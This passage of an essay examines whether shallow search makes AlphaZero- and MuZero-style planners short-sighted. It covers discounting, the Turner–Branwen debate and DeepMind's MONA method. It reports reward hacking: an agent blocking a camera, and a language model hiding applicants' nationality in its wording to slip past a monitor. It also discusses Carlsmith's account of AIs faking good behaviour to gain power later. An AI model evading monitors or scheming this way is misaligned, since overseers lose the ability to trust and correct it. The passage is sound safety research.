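The network can handle a change without deeper search if training has covered similar changes. Tamassia and Böhmer cite work by Min and Motani in which training on varied layouts of a tic-tac-toe variant helped AlphaZero adapt to new layouts. In the pawn game, the designers could train the network under both rules and give it the current rule as an input. The value head could then account for the reversed rule 50 steps ahead.

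AlphaZero therefore relies on its value network to estimate familiar kinds of distant outcome, and can respond to a new kind only when its search reaches it. MuZero cannot respond even then, because its search would still return predictions learned under the old rule. It would start to avoid the pawn only after playing games under the new rule and training on their results.

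## Does a short search make a system short-sighted?

AI safety researchers are interested in myopic systems, meaning systems whose choices ignore distant consequences. Many of the plans that worry these researchers pay off only after a delay. A system might acquire resources now to use later, or behave well while people are watching because it expects more freedom afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) add in *MONA* that longer tasks give an agent more opportunity to tamper with the tools its overseers rely on. A myopic system would have no reason to give something up now for a delayed benefit. If a short search made a system myopic, designers could get this protection by limiting how many steps the system looks ahead.

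### The argument from search depth

The reasoning has three steps:

1. The planner simulates only D steps.
2. What it does not simulate cannot affect its choice.
3. So a consequence more than D steps away cannot affect its choice.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is true of any search with a depth cap. Premise 2 is false when the program scores its leaves with values trained on later outcomes. Suppose a five-step chess search can reach position X or position Y. In self-play, White won 60% of the games that passed through X and 40% of those that passed through Y, and lost the rest. Most of those games ended about 80 moves later. A well-trained value head scores X at +0.2 and Y at −0.2, so the search heads for X without having simulated any of the wins that make it the better choice.

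Premise 2 holds if neither the leaf scores nor the policy head's priors depend on anything that happens after the leaf, as in a search that gives every leaf a value of zero and every action the same prior. It also holds for kinds of outcomes that never occurred in training. In the pawn game, for example, the reversed rule affected AlphaZero's choices only once its search could reach the end of the game.

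Handwritten leaf scores are a less obvious case. A chess program that counts pieces at the leaf bases its score only on that position. But its designers chose to count pieces because extra pieces tend to lead to a win much later, so the score reflects some of the designers' foresight even though the program has none of its own.

Capping the search depth of a trained AlphaZero would therefore mostly make it worse at checking its next few moves. It would still prefer positions that tend to lead to a win 80 moves later. MuZero on Atari is an extreme example, since it still plays well with a single simulation.

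### Shortening the horizon in the search or in the value target

Designers could instead lower the discount factor, and the effect depends on where they lower it. If a search is five steps deep and a reward is 100 decisions away, MuZero's usual γ of 0.997 gives the reward a weight of 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 0.74. The search discounts the reward over the first five steps, and the leaf value discounts it over the remaining 95.

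Now suppose the designers lower the discount to 0.9 in the search but leave the trained value head alone. The search multiplies the leaf value by 0.9⁵, and the leaf value still discounts the remaining 95 steps at 0.997:

0.9⁵ × 0.997⁹⁵ ≈ 0.44

If they use 0.9 in the value target instead, retrain the value head and leave the search at 0.997, the weight is

0.997⁵ × 0.9⁹⁵ ≈ 0.00004

The last column of the table gives the size the distant reward needs in order to outweigh one point now.

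| Where γ = 0.9 applies | Weight of the distant reward | Points needed to outweigh 1 point now |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| Search only | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Value target only | 0.00004 | about 22,600 |
| Both | 0.00003 | about 37,600 |

The search-only change is even weaker than one would expect from the 0.44 figure. If all the leaves are five steps deep, the change shrinks every leaf value by the same factor. The program gives relatively more weight to points within the next five steps, but its choice between two distant rewards stays the same.

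It also distorts the comparison between moves when their leaves lie at different depths. The same reward 100 decisions away has a weight of 0.54 through a leaf three steps deep and 0.33 through a leaf eight steps deep, so a move can look better only because the search has examined it less deeply.

These figures are for a program that has finished training. If MuZero also used the lower discount in its searches during training, the search values would enter its value targets and the effect would build up. Each target would discount ten decisions at 0.997 and then use the value of a search that discounts five more at 0.9. Once training had settled, the weight of the distant reward would fall to about 0.02. AlphaZero's value targets contain no search values, so the same change would affect them only by changing the moves it plays.

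Retraining the value head is still not enough, because the policy head was trained on searches that used the old values. Suppose the old policy head gives a prior of 0.95 to the move that leads to the distant reward and 0.01 to the move that immediately earns a point. After 50 simulations through the first move, its bonus in the pUCT formula is still nearly twice that of the untried move. In MuZero, the untried move also starts with an average value of 0, the bottom of the rescaled range. Without the noise that training adds at the root, a search of 50 simulations never tries this move, whatever value the new value head would give it.

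In most of the tasks Hamrick and colleagues tested, the policy head alone achieved most of MuZero's performance. A designer who wants a short-sighted player would therefore have to shorten the value targets and then retrain the policy head on searches that use the new values.

### Whether a value estimate pursues anything

One objection to this account is that the value network only summarises past games. It holds something like a very large set of averages and has no goals, so calling a program far-sighted because of it seems wrong.

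A chess opening book that lists the win rate of each move has no goal either, but a player who follows it chooses a move because of how earlier games ended, perhaps 60 moves later. If those games had ended differently, the player would choose a different move. Distant outcomes can therefore influence a choice even if the system doesn't represent them as a goal. The argument from search depth is that distant outcomes have no such influence, so showing that the network has no goal doesn't support it.

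The essay *Optimisation* (2026) describes two ways something can become good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide its behaviour, or a selection process may have favoured behaviour that achieves it. The essay adds that many cases are a mixture. AlphaZero is one, since its search compares predicted positions using scores that training has shaped.

A player that works out each move from the goal of winning can behave identically to one that relies on a summary of old games until something changes. If a rule changed, only the first would adapt as soon as it learned of the change. For safety, relying on a summary may therefore make a system less flexible than a planner with an explicit goal, but it does not make the system short-sighted.

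### Turner and Branwen on what AlphaZero optimises

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen have argued over whether AlphaZero optimises winning or only something that correlated with winning during training.

The dispute grew out of Turner's (2022) essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, whereas many people assume that a system trained by reinforcement learning will try to obtain reward. If a robot earns reward for putting away rubbish, training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up, but does not by itself create a desire for the reward signal. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

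In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without planning. In the essay itself, Turner wrote that its main lessons should carry over to systems that plan with a model, although the type of system will affect which values it develops.

Branwen objected that treating planners such as AlphaZero as an exception leaves out the systems that matter most, since capable agents will plan. Turner replied that the argument holds even for AlphaZero, because at nearly every leaf the search uses a learned network's score instead of the game's result. The network may have learned to score something that accompanied winning in past games, such as capturing pieces, and searching with those scores would make the program pursue captures. Turner accepts that reward would be the target if most of the program's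 optimisation came from searching on the reward itself.

Branwen argues that, given enough simulations, MCTS examines the whole game tree and scores every finished game by its true result, so errors in the value estimates stop affecting the outcome of the search. On this view the network is a cache that saves the search from recomputing results, and adding a cache does not change what a function computes. The value estimates come from the reward, and further training corrects them. Branwen also notes that such programs give up pieces or territory when ahead to make the win safer, and take large risks when behind, as one would expect if only the result counts.

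The convergence argument is correct for a finite game when the search uses the game's actual rules. The bonus for an untried move keeps growing as simulations pass through its parent position, so the search eventually tries every move. But chess has about 35 legal moves in each position, so there are more than 10¹²⁰ possible lines of 80 moves, counting both players' moves, which is far more than any search can examine in practice.

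Errors remain at practical search sizes. KataGo still loses its ring-shaped groups, and Grupen and colleagues found thousands of badly scored positions near the end of small games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) examines the same gap between strong and perfect play in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a bar, because the correct result of each position is known in both.

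The comparison with a cache is also imperfect because a cache only returns stored answers, whereas the value network scores positions that no search has examined. For MuZero, even an unlimited search would converge on the results its learned model predicts, which may differ from those of the real game.

Turner's example of capturing pieces is weak for the strongest programs, because they sacrifice pieces more readily than a program that valued pieces for their own sake would. Chess also cannot show whether AlphaZero is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since the program gets the reward for a win exactly when it wins.

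Whether AlphaZero optimises winning or the network's estimate of winning depends on the stage of the game. In the opening, every leaf score is an estimate. In the last few moves, many simulations reach finished games, so the search uses true results and Turner's condition is met.

The answer also depends on whether the program is still training. Branwen's description fits search combined with continued training, which corrects errors in positions that the program visits, while Turner's fits a program whose network no longer changes, as in the pawn game with its reversed rule.

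Neither position supports the argument that a short search makes a system short-sighted. On Branwen's view, the program aims for a result far beyond the depth of its search, and on Turner's, it aims for features that training selected because they led to that result.

### After the game ends

AlphaZero's and MuZero's value targets all stop at the end of the game, so they include nothing from later games. Two moves that lead to the same result get the same target, even if one would make later games easier to win.

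Training a system in separate episodes does not necessarily make it indifferent to what happens after an episode. *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, explains why by separating two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural unit that the designers choose, such as one game of chess. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actively punishes a system for failing to optimise. Designers have to examine the training method to find out how long the incentivized episode is.

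In a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues, which Carlsmith reports, some agents learned to benefit later days even though their training ignored those days' rewards. Each day was a separate episode in which the agent either took 1 point for itself or gave 10 points to the next day's agent. Simple policy gradient agents learned to take the point. Of five Q-learning agents in one plot, three learned to take the point and two gave almost 90% of the time.

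This happens because Q-learning scores an action by the average reward that came with it. Suppose an agent gives for 20 days and then takes for 20 days. On the first day it receives nothing, and on each of the other 19 days of giving it receives 10 points from the previous day's giving, for an average of 9.5. On the first day of taking it receives 11 points, and on each of the other 19 it receives 1, for an average of 1.5. Giving scores higher, although taking would have earned one more point on any single day. The agent's past choices affect its rewards, and the averages credit the benefit of giving to the next day's action.

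Selecting among agents, in addition to training them, can have a similar effect. Carlsmith describes a simplified example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, and the designers keep the one that does best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice earlier games to improve its last one, this selection would favour agents that did so, even if the training within each game did not depend on any other game.

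A system can also acquire goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode without any training pressure toward such goals. Carlsmith imagines training a system to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The goals "collect coins for ten minutes" and "collect coins forever" earn the same reward, so training could produce either one, and might produce the second, perhaps because it is simpler. Similarly, evolution has had only a few billion years to select for anything, yet some people care about what happens in a trillion years.

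The case that AlphaZero is indifferent to what happens after a chess game rests more on what the game contains than on the fact that its training labels stop when the game ends. Its only actions are legal moves, its input describes nothing outside the game, and a standard game starts from the same position whatever happened in the previous one. Go-Exploit differs on the last point because some of its games start from positions that earlier games reached, so a move can affect where a later game begins. The label for that move still contains only the result of its own game, so training gives no credit for this effect. A system that acts in the real world keeps its surroundings from one episode to the next and may be able to notice this, so the fact that its labels stop at the end of an episode is much weaker evidence of indifference.

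### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a training method that uses the difference between short-sighted optimisation and short-sighted behaviour. The method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), targets multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would not want, and in the multi-step kind it needs at least two steps to do so.

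Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0, and adds a number from an overseer:

MONA reward = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can therefore learn the first step of a long plan if the overseer thinks it is a good step. It gains nothing from a first step whose only benefit is a later reward that the overseer did not foresee.

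One test, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point, and every other step loses 0.01. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended behaviour is to push in one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Without discounting, the second point outweighs the extra step penalties unless it takes 100 or more extra steps. The approval in this test was the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, which gives no credit for blocking the camera.

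The fully myopic agent did not learn to block the camera, but agents that optimised over more steps did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released reference data that ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and MONA with perfect approval in 0.0%. In this toy environment the overseer already knows the right behaviour, so the result shows that the method works as designed but not how well it would work with a fallible overseer.

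The approval occupies the same place in the formula as a leaf value. Farquhar and colleagues also define a version that optimises over M further steps and then adds the approval at the cut-off:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴹr_M + approval at step M+1

This is the score that MuZero backs up from a leaf, except that the approval replaces v and the last term has no discount. A fully myopic MONA agent resembles a one-step search with a far-sighted evaluator. Any distant consequence that the overseer foresees can change what the agent learns to do. MuZero uses its value head during play, whereas the MONA agent needs the approval only in training.

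The more important difference is that AlphaZero's value head learns from the results of its own games, while the approval in MONA must not depend on the observed results of the agent's actions. AlphaZero can therefore credit a move for reasons that no person understands.

In a second task, Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens without that rule. A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

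With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, although its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide the nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the test applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the nationality, and the same change did not affect it.

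The researchers then replaced the approval with the result a frozen copy of the model got by finishing the task. This is similar to how AlphaGo Zero's predecessors scored a leaf by playing the game to the end. The hidden signal came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy's decision. Training stayed myopic throughout, so the signal must have come through the approval.

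The rule against using outcomes can make good moves harder to learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it, a problem that a value network trained on results doesn't have.

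MONA also does nothing about hacks that take a single step, such as code that stores the expected answers to its tests. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, and it may pursue a multi-step hack because of earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and suggest better monitoring first.

Much therefore depends on the quality of the approval. In the Camera Dropbox test, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do well when approval was noisier, which brings back some of the risk. In small pilot runs, Heath replaced the perfect overseer with trained ones. With the best of these, the agent did no reward hacking, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, far less often than with perfect approval.
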